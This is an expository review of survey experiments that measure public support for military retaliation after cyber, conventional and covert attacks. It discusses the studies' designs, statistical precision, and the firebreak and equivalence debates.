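# Public Support for Retaliation After Cyber, Conventional and Covert Attacks: The Experimental Evidence

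## What the experiments measure and why it matters

Over the past decade, political scientists have used survey experiments to study how people want their country to respond when another state attacks it. They randomly assign people to read different versions of a short account of a fictional attack, then compare their answers. Much of this work starts from the practical question of whether the public would want the same response if foreign hackers destroyed a power station as it would if foreign missiles did, with the same repair bill and number of deaths.

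Governments planning an attack, or trying to deter one, would like to know whether public support for retaliation depends only on the damage or also on the weapon. If only the damage matters, malware that wrecks a power station brings the attacker as close to war as a missile would. If the weapon matters too, a state may be able to cause damage by hacking that it would not risk causing with an air strike.

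The usual reason for surveying the public, which Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) give in *Responding to Uncertainty*, is that public support for a conflict may encourage a government to fight and public opposition may restrain it. Kreps and Das (2017), in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, argued that writers on cyber security had often overlooked the public. Surveys of the public cannot show, however, whether leaders actually follow opinion after an attack.

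Real cases are also a poor source of evidence. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, point out that covert operations are hard to observe, and that many hostile acts short of war unfold slowly and involve several actors. Experiments can use fictional attacks instead, so that the researcher decides what happened.

### How a survey experiment works

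Take an invented example. A polling firm recruits 1,000 American adults, and a computer assigns each of them at random to one of two versions of a short text, which researchers call a vignette. Half of them read this:

> A foreign country's military has used malicious software to destroy the turbines of a power station in Ohio. Nobody died. About 300,000 homes lost electricity for two days, and repairs will cost $200 million.

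The other half read the same text, except that the foreign military "has fired missiles" to destroy the turbines. Everyone then answers one question about whether the United States should carry out an airstrike on that country in response.

Suppose 190 of the 500 people who read about software answer yes (38%), compared with 265 of the 500 who read about missiles (53%), a difference of 15 percentage points. The researcher assigned people to the two groups at random, so each group should contain similar proportions of veterans, Republicans and quick-tempered people, and the weapon is the only systematic difference between them. Chance could still produce a small gap. The standard error of the difference is √(0.38 × 0.62/500 + 0.53 × 0.47/500), or about 3.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 21 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

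The 15-point gap is more trustworthy than either the 38% or the 53%. If the question mentioned the risk to American pilots, both percentages would probably fall, but the gap might stay about the same. However, random assignment does not stop people from filling in details the text leaves out. Someone who reads about missiles may picture a more reckless enemy, or assume that more missiles are coming, and may be reacting to that.

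Researchers try to close such gaps by holding the facts constant. Sukin and Hedgecock gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy a vignette about an attack on American forces in Somalia. They varied the type of attack (cyber or armed) and the attacker (the Iranian army, insurgents with Iranian sponsorship, or insurgents with no named sponsor). Every version had the same casualties, four US soldiers and eight Somali civilians, and the cadets had already read definitions of cyber and armed conflict. Sukin and Hedgecock named real countries because they expected cadets to guess which real country an invented one was based on. About 120 cadets read each of the six versions, but a comparison of cyber and armed attacks can pool the three attackers, which gives about 370 cadets on each side. A drawback of holding the casualties constant is that cadets who read about a cyberattack had to accept that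 it had caused a dozen casualties in a coastal city, with no explanation of how.

A conjoint experiment varies many features of the attack at once. The researcher might draw the attacker from a list of four, the weapon from a list of two, and the number of deaths, the cost of the damage and the certainty about the attacker from lists of three, which makes 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 216 possible attacks. Each respondent judges a handful of them, often two side by side. To estimate the effect of the weapon, the researcher averages support for retaliation over all the missile attacks, whatever their other features, and subtracts the average for all the cyberattacks. The same procedure works for the other features and puts every effect on one scale, so the researcher can check whether ten deaths change support more than a switch of weapon does.

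Each of those effects is an average over the mix of attacks that the researcher chose. If a third of the scenarios kill thousands of people, and nearly everyone wants war in those, the weapon will look less important than it would in a set of bloodless attacks. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* reports a discrete-choice experiment, a close relative of the conjoint, with 2,025 US respondents. It tested whether doubt about who attacked matters more when the suspect is an ally or a rival.

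### Effects, means and covertness

Three rival predictions organise most of this research. The effects-based prediction is that people respond to the harm an attack does, in deaths, destruction, disruption and money, whatever the weapon. This idea began as military doctrine. In 2011 the US government committed to answering hostile acts in cyberspace as it would any other threat to the country, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Officials launch U.S. International Cyber Strategy*. That June UPI (2011), relaying a Wall Street Journal story, described an idea gaining ground at the Pentagon called "equivalence", under which the United States could answer a cyberattack with force if it caused the death, damage or high-level disruption of a traditional military attack. The Atlantic Council's *Pentagon warns that destructive cyber attacks may prompt military retaliation* reproduces an unnamed military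 official's remark that if an enemy shut down the American power grid, "maybe we will put a missile down one of your smokestacks."

US policy still leaves that option open. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the administration promised not to confine its responses to the cyber realm, a line that CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* singles out as critical. This commitment is weaker than equivalence because it keeps every means of response available without tying the response to the damage.

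In *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*, Farrell and Glaser (2017) explain the reasoning behind the doctrine. If an adversary sabotages a dam and causes a flood, the victim suffers the same harm whether the adversary used code or explosives. If states care mainly about this harm, a threat deters according to how much harm it would inflict and how likely the state is to carry it out, so the threatened retaliation need not be in kind. The United States has long acted on this logic. It relied partly on tactical nuclear weapons to deter a conventional Soviet land attack, and it has kept a nuclear option against biological weapons, which it does not possess.

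Farrell and Glaser go on to argue that kinetic retaliation, meaning physical force, will often be the better threat. A state can display its aircraft in exercises, but it cannot easily test a cyber weapon on an enemy's network, because the enemy might detect the test, take it as a provocation and repair the flaw the weapon exploits. It is also uncertain how far the damage from a cyber weapon would spread, so leaders may hesitate to use one, and the enemy may count on their hesitation.

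The effects-based view concerns what governments should threaten, and it doesn't show that voters feel the same about malware as about missiles. Researchers who test it on the public have turned a strategic argument into a hypothesis about psychology.

Farrell and Glaser themselves doubted that only damage matters. They use the word "saliencies" for distinctions that stand out to both sides, so that crossing one looks like a larger step than the damage would suggest. The difference between economic loss and physical destruction is probably one. The difference between cyber and kinetic attack may be another, and if it is, a missile fired in reply to a cyberattack will look like escalation even if both attacks do equal harm. They cite the cyber strategist Martin Libicki, who warned that a kinetic response would exchange the limited risks of escalation in cyberspace for a "nearly unlimited risk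 of violent escalation".

Under the means-based prediction, which applies this idea to the public, people should want a milder reply to a cyberattack than to a kinetic attack that does the same harm. Hedgecock and Sukin cite a 2019 study in which Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found such a gap and called it a firebreak. Farrell and Glaser were mostly worried about the means of the reply, whereas the experiments mostly vary the means of the original attack.

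Farrell and Glaser also assume that the victim knows who attacked. Doctrine in 2011 had a similar gap, since by UPI's account the Pentagon's report did not address how Washington could be certain of an attack's origin. Hedgecock and Sukin base their prediction about covertness on this uncertainty. They treat covertness as how sure the victim is about the attacker and how long it takes to find out. Victims of cyberattacks often discover them late and cannot be sure who was behind them. A public that seems lenient towards cyberattacks may therefore be responding to doubt about who attacked, in which case it should be just as lenient about an untraceable bomb. Hedgecock and Sukin distinguish this doubt from deniability, the attacker's ability to disown an attack even when hardly anyone believes the denial. Their example is the "little green men" in Ukraine, whose origin, they write, was hardly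 in question.

The example of the Ohio power station shows how an experiment can distinguish between the predictions. If the effects-based view is right, the 15-point gap should not exist, and adding 50 deaths to both versions should substantially raise support for an airstrike. If the means-based view is right, the gap should persist even with the deaths added. If the covertness-based view is right, the gap should shrink once both versions state that the government identified the attacker with certainty on the same day. People may respond to all three factors at once, and it is then useful to measure how much each one affects support. An experiment that varies only the words "cyberattack" and "missile attack" cannot separate these effects, because respondents may assume that the cyberattack was smaller and harder to trace.

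### The escalation ladder and the kinds of answer

Researchers compare responses of different severity using an escalation ladder, which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn introduced in 1965. His ladder had 44 rungs, with economic measures on the second and nuclear war at the top. Six thresholds between rungs marked where the character of the conflict changed sharply.

In *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Morgan and colleagues (2008) define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that "crosses threshold(s) considered significant by one or more of the participants." An increase in violence is therefore not escalation unless at least one participant thinks it crosses a significant threshold. Once Germany had introduced gas in the First World War, neither side seems to have regarded Allied gas attacks as much of a further step. American submarines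 went from sinking few Japanese merchant ships to destroying Japan's economy without any single action changing the terms of the war, whereas the atomic bombing of Hiroshima changed them in a day.

Because thresholds exist in the minds of the participants, one side can cross a threshold without knowing it, which Morgan and colleagues call inadvertent escalation. This risk is a large part of the reason researchers ask people where they think the thresholds are. Sukin and Hedgecock cite work by Erik Lin-Greenberg, who surveyed political elites in the United States, Singapore and India and found that how intense an action seems depends on its visibility as well as the damage it does. Two attacks with equal effects can therefore be on different rungs of the escalation ladder because one is easier to see.

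Survey results often blur together whether people want any retaliation, whether they want escalation, and how intense a reply they prefer. The answers to these questions can differ widely. In another invented example, two groups of 100 people each choose one reply from a list.

| Preferred reply | After a cyberattack | After a missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 |
| Sanctions | 30 | 20 |
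| Cyber operation | 20 | 15 |
| Airstrike | 30 | 55 |

After the cyberattack, 80 people want some retaliation, compared with 90 after the missile attack. If sanctions do not count as retaliation, the numbers are 50 and 70. The public's response is also less intense after the cyberattack, with 30 people wanting an airstrike compared with 55 after the missile attack. But escalation is higher after the cyberattack, because the 30 people who would answer malware with an airstrike are crossing a threshold that the attacker did not cross, while the 55 who would answer missiles with an airstrike are only matching the attack. One researcher could report from this table that cyberattacks restrain the public, and another that they provoke escalation.

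Sukin and Hedgecock's argument about deniable attacks depends on this distinction. They note that one step up from the first rung of a ten-rung ladder leads to a very different place than one step up from the ninth. Deniable attacks sit low on the ladder, where a further step has less serious consequences, so they expect victims to escalate more often after such attacks but still respond more mildly. In their experiment, cadets could choose a kinetic operation, a cyber operation, a nonmilitary measure such as sanctions, or no response, and could target Iran or the insurgents. A kinetic response to a cyberattack counted as escalation, and so did striking the sponsor after an attack by its proxy, meaning an armed group that acts on a state's behalf. Under those rules, no available response to an armed attack by the Iranian army could count as escalation. Some of the difference in escalation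 rates between deniable and open attacks therefore results from the coding, so the results on intensity are easier to interpret.

The choice of measure may also explain some apparent contradictions between studies. Hedgecock and Sukin found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack, and concluded there was no evidence for the effects-based view. In a survey described in Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that people chose harsher retaliation as the harm increased. Both findings can be true if most people support retaliating even after a small attack, but want a harsher response to a large one.

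## Cyber and conventional attacks that do the same damage

The firebreak claim comes from an experiment by Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and Jacquelyn Schneider, then at the Naval War College. They published the full study in 2019 but had already summarised it on the political science site Good Authority before the Trump administration released its first Nuclear Posture Review. The review was rumoured to threaten a nuclear response to a major cyberattack on American infrastructure. Kreps and Schneider doubted that adversaries would believe such a threat unless Americans widely supported it, so they tested public support for it.

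### The Kreps and Schneider experiment

The researchers recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read about an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States. Depending on the version, the attacker used a cyberattack, airstrikes or nuclear weapons. The damage was severe in some versions and milder in others. Severe damage meant many people killed or injured, huge costs or radioactive fallout. Respondents then said what kind of retaliation they would support.

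When the attack had killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents were willing to retaliate with airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55% if it was a conventional attack and 62% if it was nuclear. Respondents considered a nuclear response to a cyberattack excessive.

The precision of the 13-point gap depends on how many people read each version, and the summary gives only the total. Suppose Kreps and Schneider divided 1,100 people evenly among six versions (three weapons, two levels of severity). About 183 people would have read each one, and the standard error of the gap would be √(0.42 × 0.58/183 + 0.55 × 0.45/183), or about 5.2 points. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 23 points. With nine versions the interval would be about 1 to 25 points, and with twelve it would include zero. The 20-point gap between cyber and nuclear attacks would be statistically significant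 under any of these divisions, but the 7-point gap between conventional and nuclear attacks would not be, even with six versions. Kreps and Schneider also report a statistically significant cyber discount for attacks with similar consequences in general, so the evidence that a discount exists doesn't depend on this one comparison, though its size is much less certain.

Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample of Americans. *Generalizability of Survey Experiments* compares 20 experiments run on both Mechanical Turk and a population-based sample, and many of the treatment effects were similar. This is a reason to trust the difference between the 42% and the 55% more than either percentage.

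The gap could mean that respondents were more lenient towards cyberattacks. Or they may have wanted to punish cyberattacks just as much but disliked being the first side to drop bombs, since an airstrike is escalation after malware but not after another airstrike. Support for an airstrike was highest in the nuclear version, which fits the second explanation because an airstrike is a step down from a nuclear attack. But Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, reports that many respondents would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack as damaging as a conventional one, which a reluctance to bomb first can't explain.

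### What the firebreak claim implies

A firebreak is a strip of cleared land that stops a fire from spreading. Nuclear strategists borrowed the word for the divide between conventional and nuclear weapons, and Kreps and Schneider applied it to the divide between cyber and physical force.

In *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, Schneider (2020) lists features that strengthen a threshold, including treaties that punish violators, agreed definitions, a long precedent such as the non-use of nuclear weapons, and costly public declarations. The cyber threshold has had few of these, and Schneider considers its strength highly uncertain. She is also unsure where cyber operations belong on the escalation ladder if they have violent, strategic or overt effects or target nuclear command and control. The attack that killed thousands in her experiment with Kreps falls in this group.

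Schneider points out that American strategy needs both a low threshold, so that other states do not answer American hacking with violence, and a high one, so that they do not dare to launch strategic cyberattacks on the United States. If the public treats all hacking as less serious than bombing, this helps with the low threshold but undermines the high one. Schneider makes a similar point in Good Authority's *Are cyber operations a U.S. retaliatory option for the Saudi oil field* about American cyber operations against Iran, which are hard to detect and trace. This makes them less likely to escalate a conflict but also less useful as a warning.

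### The same attack in three countries

The largest test of the cyber discount outside the United States used television news instead of written vignettes. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) ran a pilot with 180 people and a main experiment in October 2018 with 1,848, about 600 each from the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. They made realistic breaking-news clips with the logos of NBC News, Sky News and Israel's Channel 2, and used the same presenter in every country.

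In the lethal versions, a cyber or conventional terrorist attack derailed a train, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the non-lethal versions, the attackers targeted the railway's headquarters and stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. A control group watched nothing. Everyone then used a scale from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely) to rate their support for four responses: cyber strikes and missile strikes, each against military or civilian targets. The table shows the average of those ratings.

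| Version | United States | United Kingdom | Israel | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, lethal | 3.24 | 2.55 | 3.98 | 3.26 |
| Conventional, lethal | 3.21 | 2.80 | 4.23 | 3.42 |
| Cyber, non-lethal | 2.95 | 2.40 | 3.64 | 3.02 |
| Conventional, non-lethal | 3.07 | 2.53 | 4.07 | 3.23 |
| No video | 3.45 | 2.61 | 4.23 | 3.33 |

Nationality mattered far more than whether the attack was cyber or conventional. Israelis scored 1.43 points higher than Britons after seeing the same lethal conventional attack. The largest gap between cyber and conventional attacks in any country was 0.43 points, for non-lethal attacks in Israel.

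Shandler and colleagues conclude that cyber terrorism brings less support for retaliation than conventional terrorism only when nobody dies, but their estimates do not establish that deaths close the gap. After they adjusted for politics, age, gender and other characteristics, support was 0.15 points lower after the lethal cyberattack than after the lethal conventional attack. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.079), and the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.32 points lower to 0.02 points higher. That interval includes a gap as large as the 0.22 points they found for non-lethal attacks.

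The data do not show that deaths remove the cyber discount. The discount was 0.15 points for lethal attacks and 0.22 for non-lethal ones, but the difference of 0.07 has a standard error of about 0.12. With lethal and non-lethal attacks pooled, support was 0.19 points lower after cyber attacks than after conventional ones (p = 0.002). Separately, support was 0.21 points lower after non-lethal attacks than after lethal ones (p = 0.001). The simplest interpretation is that the weapon and the deaths each matter a little, and that the cyber discount is about the same size whether or not anyone dies.

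The non-lethal comparison also has its own weakness, because stealing from credit cards is common among criminal hackers but an unusual goal for conventional terrorists. Shandler and colleagues suggest that viewers may have associated the non-lethal cyberattack with crime, in which case part of the gap reflects a difference in how people respond to crime and terrorism.

The American sample showed no clear discount. Americans who saw the lethal cyberattack were marginally more supportive of retaliation than those who saw the lethal conventional attack. But with about 119 Americans per version, the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from roughly 0.26 points lower to 0.35 points higher, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest discount. The apparent conflict with Kreps and Schneider may also reflect differences in the number of deaths (seven in one experiment, thousands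 in the other) and in the questions asked. Kreps and Schneider's figures are for airstrikes alone, while Shandler and colleagues averaged support for missile strikes and cyber strikes. If people prefer to retaliate in kind, a cyberattack will raise support for cyber strikes and lower it for missile strikes, and the average will hide both changes. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans support retaliation in kind against cyberattacks, but also support going further as the harm increases.

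Shandler and colleagues had not expected the control group to support retaliation so strongly. Participants in this group had to say how their country should respond to an attack they knew nothing about, and the researchers suspected that they had imagined a very bad one. A follow-up experiment with 737 people confirmed that those who saw no video imagined terrorism with many casualties. The clips therefore did not raise support for retaliation above the control group's level. The non-lethal cyber clip lowered it, because the attack it showed was milder than the one people had imagined.

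### Emotions and the wish to retaliate

Earlier psychological research gave little reason to expect a cyber discount. Michael Gross, Daphna Canetti and Dana Vashdi studied reactions to cyber terrorism in 2016 and 2017. *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019) summarises their 2016 article as finding that the psychological effects of cyber threats may rival those of traditional terrorism, depending on who the attackers and victims are. Victims respond with fear and demand that the government protect them through surveillance and stronger regulation. Another 2017 study, by Canetti and others, reported that personal insecurity and the stress hormone cortisol both rose after cyberattacks.

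*Beyond kinetic harm and towards a dynamic conceptualization of cyberterrorism* (2020) cites the Gross team's work as experimental evidence that cyber terrorism has significant psychological effects even without physical harm. It also describes a study by Sophia Backhaus and colleagues, which found that cyber and conventional terrorism caused similar emotions and that these did not depend on whether the attack was lethal. If people feel much the same after both kinds of attack, it is unclear why they should want less retaliation after a cyber attack, a puzzle that Hedgecock and Sukin raise about the cyber discount.

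Shandler and colleagues measured anxiety and anger, again on a scale from 1 to 6. All four clips raised both emotions well above the control group's levels. Across the three countries, anger averaged 2.21 after the lethal cyberattack and 2.38 after the lethal conventional attack. It averaged 1.82 after the non-lethal cyberattack and 2.17 after the non-lethal conventional attack. Participants were angrier when passengers died, which differs from what Backhaus and colleagues found.

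Shandler and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect on support for retaliation ran through anger. They first estimated that the cyber clips raised anger by 0.658 points compared with no clip. They then estimated that, among people who had seen the same kind of clip or none, each extra point of anger went with 0.153 points more support for retaliation. Multiplying the two gives about 0.10 points of extra support through anger. For the conventional clips, the same calculation gives 0.910 × 0.120, or about 0.11. Anxiety and a sense of threat did not link the clips to support for retaliation in the same way.

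In Shandler and colleagues' data, people who saw a cyber clip supported retaliation 0.31 points *less* than people who saw nothing, yet the researchers describe anger as explaining a substantial part of an increase in support. Anger raised support by 0.10 points, while everything else about the clips, presumably including how mild they were compared with the imagined attack, lowered it by 0.41. Anger may still increase support for retaliation, but the effect is small. One step to the right on a seven-point political scale was associated with an increase of 0.245 points, more than twice as much.

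The evidence for the second step is also weaker than for the first. The researchers assigned the clips at random, so the clips caused the anger, but they did not assign the anger itself at random. People who anger easily may also favour military force for other reasons, and the estimated effect of anger would then include the effect of temperament. Shandler and colleagues checked for this and concluded that only an implausibly strong hidden factor would overturn the result. They also cite a multi-country study by Kerstin Fisk and colleagues in which only respondents who reported anger after a terrorist threat became more supportive of drone strikes.

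### Possible reasons for the discount

Anger can explain little of the discount in these data. The lethal cyberattack made people 0.17 points less angry than the lethal conventional attack did, and each point of anger was associated with 0.12 to 0.15 points more support. This difference in anger would therefore lower support by only 0.02 or 0.03 points, about a sixth of the gap in the table. For the non-lethal attacks, the same calculation attributes between a fifth and a quarter of the gap to anger. The calculation is rough and has the same weakness as the mediation analysis, but the effect of anger would have to be several times larger than it appears to explain the whole gap.

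Kreps and Schneider suggest that Americans may be unable to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of 9/11, because past cyberattacks had mostly disrupted websites, elections and financial transactions. If this unfamiliarity explains why cyberattacks draw less support for retaliation than conventional ones, showing people the harm should narrow the gap. The small gap for the derailed train fits that prediction, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence. Before running their experiment, Shandler and colleagues also considered the possibility that an unfamiliar weapon is more frightening and so increases support for retaliation.

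If people support retaliation less after cyberattacks because such attacks are new, the difference should also shrink as they hear about more destructive ones. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) mentions a 2015 cyberattack that left more than 230,000 Ukrainians without electricity in freezing conditions, a 2017 attack that put safety systems at risk at a Saudi refinery, and a 2021 incident at a Florida water plant that could have poisoned people. Researchers would have to ask the same questions every few years to find out whether such events change opinion.

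Cyberattacks are also hard to see. Kreps and Schneider note that there are no bombs or bullets to cause visceral fear, and that deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days later. *Evaluating Escalation* (Lin-Greenberg 2023) develops a framework that ranks military actions by how physically present and visible they are, and draws on a survey of foreign policy experts in several countries. The train experiment offers a partial test, because in both versions the derailment killed people at once and viewers saw it on the news. In the United Kingdom and Israel the adjusted discount was still about 0.28 points, just short of statistical significance in each country. If that discount is real, the visibility of the damage is not the whole explanation, although the invisibility of the weapon could still matter.

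Doubt about the culprit is a more plausible explanation. Kreps and Schneider argue that identifying a hacker will never be as easy as identifying who launched an airstrike or a nuclear missile. Shandler and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Eric Jardine and Nathaniel Porter, who found that ambiguity about the attacker severely reduces support for retaliation. Shandler and colleagues describe the perpetrator of the cyberattacks in their own experiment as not yet identified, but their description of the conventional versions does not mention whether the attacker had been identified. Viewers may well have assumed that investigators would soon find a bomber.

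However, doubt about the culprit does not necessarily reduce anger. Shandler and colleagues draw on research into "vicarious retribution", in which angry people become more punitive towards groups that resemble the attacker or have only a loose connection to the attack. Two people who are equally furious about an anonymous hack could still disagree about whether to punish someone or wait for evidence. The discrete-choice experiment with 2,025 Americans expressed certainty about the culprit as a percentage. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), respondents compared a cyberattack that intelligence sources were 70% certain came from China with one they were 40% certain came from the United Kingdom.

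Finally, people may fear that the other side will hack back. According to Marks, Kreps and Schneider found that people often opposed a long cyber conflict because the United States depends more on the internet than its adversaries do and would suffer more. This is a sensible reason to avoid a cyber response and may explain why many respondents didn't want one, but it is less clear why it would reduce support for airstrikes. Perhaps people who read about a deadly cyberattack concluded that the attacker could do it again, whereas people who read about an airstrike were thinking about air defences. The evidence for this explanation is mainly the reasons people gave, and people can be wrong about why they hold an opinion.

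### What people assume when they read "cyber"

In several of these explanations, changing one word also changes what respondents believe about the rest of the scenario. The political scientists Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey called the condition that experimenters need "information equivalence" in a 2018 article. All versions of a vignette must leave respondents with the same beliefs about the background facts, apart from the one feature the researcher means to vary, and random assignment alone does not guarantee this.

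Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of people who read about a missile attack assume that the government knows who fired the missiles, but only 50% of people who read about a cyberattack assume that it knows who the hackers were. Suppose also that confidence about the culprit raises support for an airstrike by 40 percentage points. Even if nobody cared about the weapon itself, this difference in beliefs would create a gap in support of 0.30 × 40, or 12 points, which is nearly the whole gap in Kreps and Schneider's experiment.

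Beliefs about intent could have a similar effect. A missile strike that kills thousands looks like a deliberate act of war, but readers may suspect that hackers who killed as many meant only to cause a blackout and lost control of their software. Readers may also doubt the death toll in the cyber version. People readily fill in missing facts, as respondents in the control group of the train experiment did when they assumed a mass-casualty attack without prompting.

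Whether this counts as a flaw depends on the question. Real cyberattacks usually involve more doubt about the attacker, so a government that wants to predict the public's first reaction may be content with an estimate that reflects everything people assume about a cyberattack. But a government that plans to publish convincing evidence of who was responsible, or an attacker who expects to be caught, needs to know whether support for retaliation would still be lower than after a conventional attack once the public knew who did it.

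A better experiment would state in every version who attacked, how sure the government is, how long it took to find out, what the attacker intended and whether further attacks are likely. It would then vary some of these facts independently of the weapon, so that researchers could compare an untraceable bomb with a hack whose source is certain. Hedgecock and Sukin did this, separately varying the means, the effects, and the certainty and timing of attribution. Respondents may still not believe that anyone could be certain who carried out a cyberattack, so researchers should ask them, after they have chosen a response, what they assumed about the attacker. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey recommend asking about background facts that the treatment should not have changed. If people who read about missiles think the attacker was more hostile before the attack than people who read about a hack do, the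 versions were not equivalent.

They also suggest letting chance determine the feature of interest within the story. For the Ohio power station, both versions could describe an enemy government that ordered its air force to destroy the turbines with missiles, and its hackers to destroy them with malware if a storm grounded the aircraft. The sky is clear in one version, and a storm grounds the aircraft in the other. American intelligence has obtained the orders, so there is no doubt about who attacked or why. The attacker's intentions, weapons and willingness to use them are the same in both versions, and so is the damage. If support for retaliation still differed, that would be much better evidence that people care about the weapon itself.

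### Evidence since 2024

No direct replication of Kreps and Schneider's experiment appears to have come out between 2024 and 2026. The closest new study is a conjoint experiment by Allison and colleagues, published in March 2026, which surveyed 1,046 American adults in January 2023. It examines the firebreak by asking which weapons Americans are willing to use rather than how they want to respond to an attack.

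Respondents read that Japan was fighting China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and that the US military was considering a strike on a munitions factory. The researchers randomly varied the target country, the weapon (cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear), the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each respondent judged ten pairs of strikes, which produced 20,920 observations.

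The number of deaths had the largest effect on support. When deaths and the chance of success were held constant, respondents preferred cyber strikes, followed by conventional, cluster, chemical, biological and nuclear strikes. The preference for cyber over conventional strikes was modest, and on average respondents neither approved nor disapproved of either. They were much more opposed to nuclear strikes. When choosing between a nuclear strike with a high chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a lower one, 76% chose the non-nuclear strike.

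This supports part of the firebreak claim, since people who prefer to use cyber weapons should also be slower to answer a hack with bombs. It does not show that they would forgive a foreign hacker more readily than a foreign bomber, and people may well be more tolerant of a weapon when their own military uses it. The information equivalence problem also remains. Allison and colleagues acknowledge that the type of weapon is a proxy for other characteristics that shape people's views. They gave respondents short descriptions of each weapon to reduce confusion, but described deaths only in words. "A massive amount" may suggest hundreds of deaths to someone reading about a cyberattack and hundreds of thousands to someone reading about a nuclear bomb, in which case the experiment did not hold deaths constant.

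## How deaths, costs and the attacker's identity change the response

Even if Americans want a milder response to a hack than to a bombing, they may still support force after some hacks. To find which features of an attack affect that support, several experiments describe only cyberattacks and vary the deaths, the cost, the attacker or the victim. These experiments cannot measure the cyber discount because they never vary the weapon. But they avoid one problem with measuring it, which is that readers imagine different background facts when they read about hackers than when they read about missiles.

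### American deaths and support for airstrikes

Kreps and Das described their 2017 experiment as the first known study of public attitudes towards cyber security. They recruited 2,000 people through Mechanical Turk and told them about a cyberattack on the United States in which Russia was the suspect. Four features of the attack each had two versions, giving 16 vignettes with about 125 readers each. The effect of each feature is the difference in responses between the roughly 1,000 people who read one version and the roughly 1,000 who read the other.

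In half of the vignettes, hackers broke into the computers of several banks and caused an uncontrolled transfer of money. Hundreds of Americans lost $3 billion in savings in the smaller version of this attack, and thousands lost $30 billion in the larger one. In the other half of the vignettes, hackers broke into several nuclear power plants and caused meltdowns and widespread radioactive contamination. The smaller version of this attack killed hundreds and gave hundreds more radiation sickness, and the larger one killed and sickened thousands. Intelligence officials said Russia was either "probably" or "almost certainly" involved, and their assessment either had bipartisan support or did not. Respondents then gave their views on four responses: gathering more information first, economic sanctions, a similar cyberattack on the perpetrator, and airstrikes against Russia.

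Support for airstrikes was about 32 percentage points higher when the attack killed Americans. About a third of all respondents supported airstrikes, which implies support of roughly 17% after the bank attacks and 49% after the meltdowns. Deaths had no effect on support for sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack. Support for sanctions had little room to rise, since 76% of independents, 81% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats already favored them.

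However, a meltdown differs from a bank theft in more than the number of deaths. It contaminates land, many people especially dread radiation, and a bank may be able to recover stolen money or refund its customers. Kreps and Das acknowledged this problem and considered it nearly inevitable in a test of fatalities. The 32 points therefore measure the effect of a deadly nuclear disaster compared with a huge theft, and the experiment cannot show how much of that effect came from the deaths alone.

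Making the attack ten times larger raised support for airstrikes by only about 4 points, which just missed statistical significance. Kreps and Das concluded that people seemed unable to distinguish between attacks that differed only by orders of magnitude. This is a little too strong, because with 1,000 people on each side of the comparison, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 8 points. But even 8 points is a quarter of the effect of switching from theft to meltdown. Hedgecock and Sukin also found that support for retaliation was high regardless of an attack's scale. Both results are consistent with people responding mainly to the kind of harm and much less to the amount.

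Kreps and Das interpret their results as public support for "equivalence", the Pentagon idea that the response should match the damage. People did want more force after a deadlier attack, which supports part of that idea. But the experiment didn't include a bombing to compare with the hacking, so it couldn't show whether people want less force after a cyberattack than after an equally harmful bombing.

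### Deaths and dollars in the same scenario

Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, used a conjoint experiment, which can separate the effect of deaths from that of other harms by varying each at random. Their hypothetical cyberattacks varied in the number of deaths, the economic damage, the type of attacker, the reason for the attack and the target, which included businesses, hospitals and the military. Respondents judged how severe an attack was and how harsh the retaliation should be, whereas Kreps and Das measured support for each form of retaliation separately.

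Americans in Leal and Musgrave's study generally preferred to reply in kind. They became willing to escalate as deaths and economic damage rose, but not in proportion to the harm. According to The World's account of the study, attacks that killed people drew the most drastic responses, but billions of dollars in damage drew the same retaliation as several deaths. Leal and Musgrave found no level of harm at which the response suddenly jumped: "There is no bright line between a severe and a less-severe attack".

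This is compatible with the large jump that Kreps and Das found when Americans died, because they tested nothing between zero deaths and hundreds, and a steep slope would look like a jump in their data. The finding on economic damage also fits theirs. If people treat billions of dollars in losses like several deaths, they should want a much harsher reply after hundreds of deaths than after a $3 billion theft.

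If "billions" meant $5 billion and "several" meant five deaths, the equivalence would imply a value of $1 billion per life. That is dozens of times the figure of somewhat over $10 million that American regulators use when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the lives it would save. Respondents are unlikely to have made this calculation. They probably took "billions" to mean a very large amount, and might have answered much the same way about hundreds of millions.

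A conjoint averages the effect of financial damage across scenarios with and without deaths, so it could also understate how much that damage matters when nobody dies. Suppose that billions in damage moved the preferred reply three steps up a ten-step scale when there were no deaths, but only half a step when there were thousands, because people already wanted a very harsh reply. If the scenarios were split evenly between the two, the average effect would be 1.75 steps, little more than half the effect in attacks without deaths.

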